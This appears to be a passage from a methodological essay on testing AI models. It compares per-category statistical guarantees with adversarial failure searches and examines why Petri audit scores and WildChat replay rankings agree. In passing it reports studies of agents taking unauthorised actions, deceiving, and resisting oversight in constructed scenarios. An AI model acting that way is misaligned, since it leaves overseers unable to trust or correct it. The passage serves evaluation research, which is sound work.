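The same idea works for categories. If the model fails on at most 1% of requests in every category, it fails on at most 1% of requests under any mix of those categories, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. This limit would still hold after a sudden rise in tax questions, which could invalidate an estimate for average traffic.

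By the rule of three, establishing with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 1% of requests in one category takes about 300 tests without a failure. Establishing this for 100 categories, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold together, takes about 760 such tests per category, or 76,000 in total. The overall claim is false if the model fails on 2% of requests in even one category, including one that hardly anyone uses.

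This doesn't entirely remove the need for a distribution. Within each category, the tests still have to resemble real requests, or the 1% limit applies only to the tester's own questions. The claim also doesn't cover requests that belong to no category. Smaller categories reduce the first problem but require more tests, and nobody can list every possible free-text input.

Some guarantees hold for every input. Emde and colleagues, for example, cap the probability of a given off-topic reply, but their method changes the system and works best for a narrow service. A search on an unmodified model normally gives only the worst case found so far, and a later search may find a worse one.

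### Reasons to search anyway

Finding a rare failure by random sampling can take millions of conversations, but a tester who suspects the cause may find it in an afternoon. If the failure could kill someone, the company should usually fix it without first working out how often it would happen.

Frequencies become relevant again when the repair also causes harm. Suppose a filter prevents the dangerous reply but also blocks one ordinary request in 1,000. At 2.6 billion messages a day, it would block about 2.6 million legitimate requests a day. The company might accept this to prevent thousands of deaths, but probably not to prevent a failure that only a tester would produce.

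Searching is also the natural way to prepare for attackers, whose requests have no stable frequency because they repeat whatever works. For security claims, Zhao recommends adversarial testing and worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning. The proposal distribution should then resemble an attacker's choices, and a test can be informative even if no ordinary user would write its input. However, a weak search may miss failures that more inventive attackers will find.

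A search can also examine situations that no usage log contains. This is useful for harmful failures, because a log would contain many examples only after the harm had happened. Anthropic has published experiments with agents in constructed situations and calls the failures "early warning signs" rather than real incidents. It wants developers and auditors to study them before agents get more authority.

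Testers can also learn about causes if they change one thing at a time. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features of an agent's environment affected its tendency to take unauthorised actions. They took explicit measures against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose a pattern and to confirm it. For example, if a tester picks the ten scenarios with the most misconduct and reports their average from the same data, the high average is partly due to chance. If misconduct rises when an agent has a certain permission, a developer can remove the permission without knowing how many agents have it, though how much this helps depends on that number.

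### Agreement between Petri and WildChat

Sheahan and Carroll checked whether a failure search ranks models in the same order as tests on ordinary conversations. The search was Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, which invents long conversations to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. They compared published Petri scores with their own results from replaying WildChat conversations. For the WildChat scores, GPT-5.4 judged whether each new reply contained anything misaligned, without using a fixed list of failures.

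Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was 0.973 and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs, so one model's position must have differed by two places between the rankings and two others' by one place. This is close agreement for two such different sets of conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and say they don't know which is right. The first is that WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what models do when the stakes are high. Easy-to-run tests on ordinary chats would then be informative about dangerous situations. The second, more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may depend mainly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, rather than on the rare and serious behaviour it was designed to find. The agreement would then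 mean only that both methods measure general quality.

The cautious explanation seems more likely because it requires no link between everyday mistakes and rare, dangerous conduct. The models' release dates could also have contributed, because scores on both measures tended to improve over time, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. A better test would compare models released at about the same time, or compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for deception alone.

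The judge could have favoured models from its own company. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat test with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a bias towards OpenAI models that both judges share.

Even a perfect match between the rankings would show only the order of the models. If Petri found misconduct in 20% of its conversations with one model and 10% with another, the rates in ordinary use might be 0.02% and 0.01%, or 2% and 1.9%. Both pairs fit the same ranking, but the first model's rate is double the second's in one pair and only slightly higher in the other.
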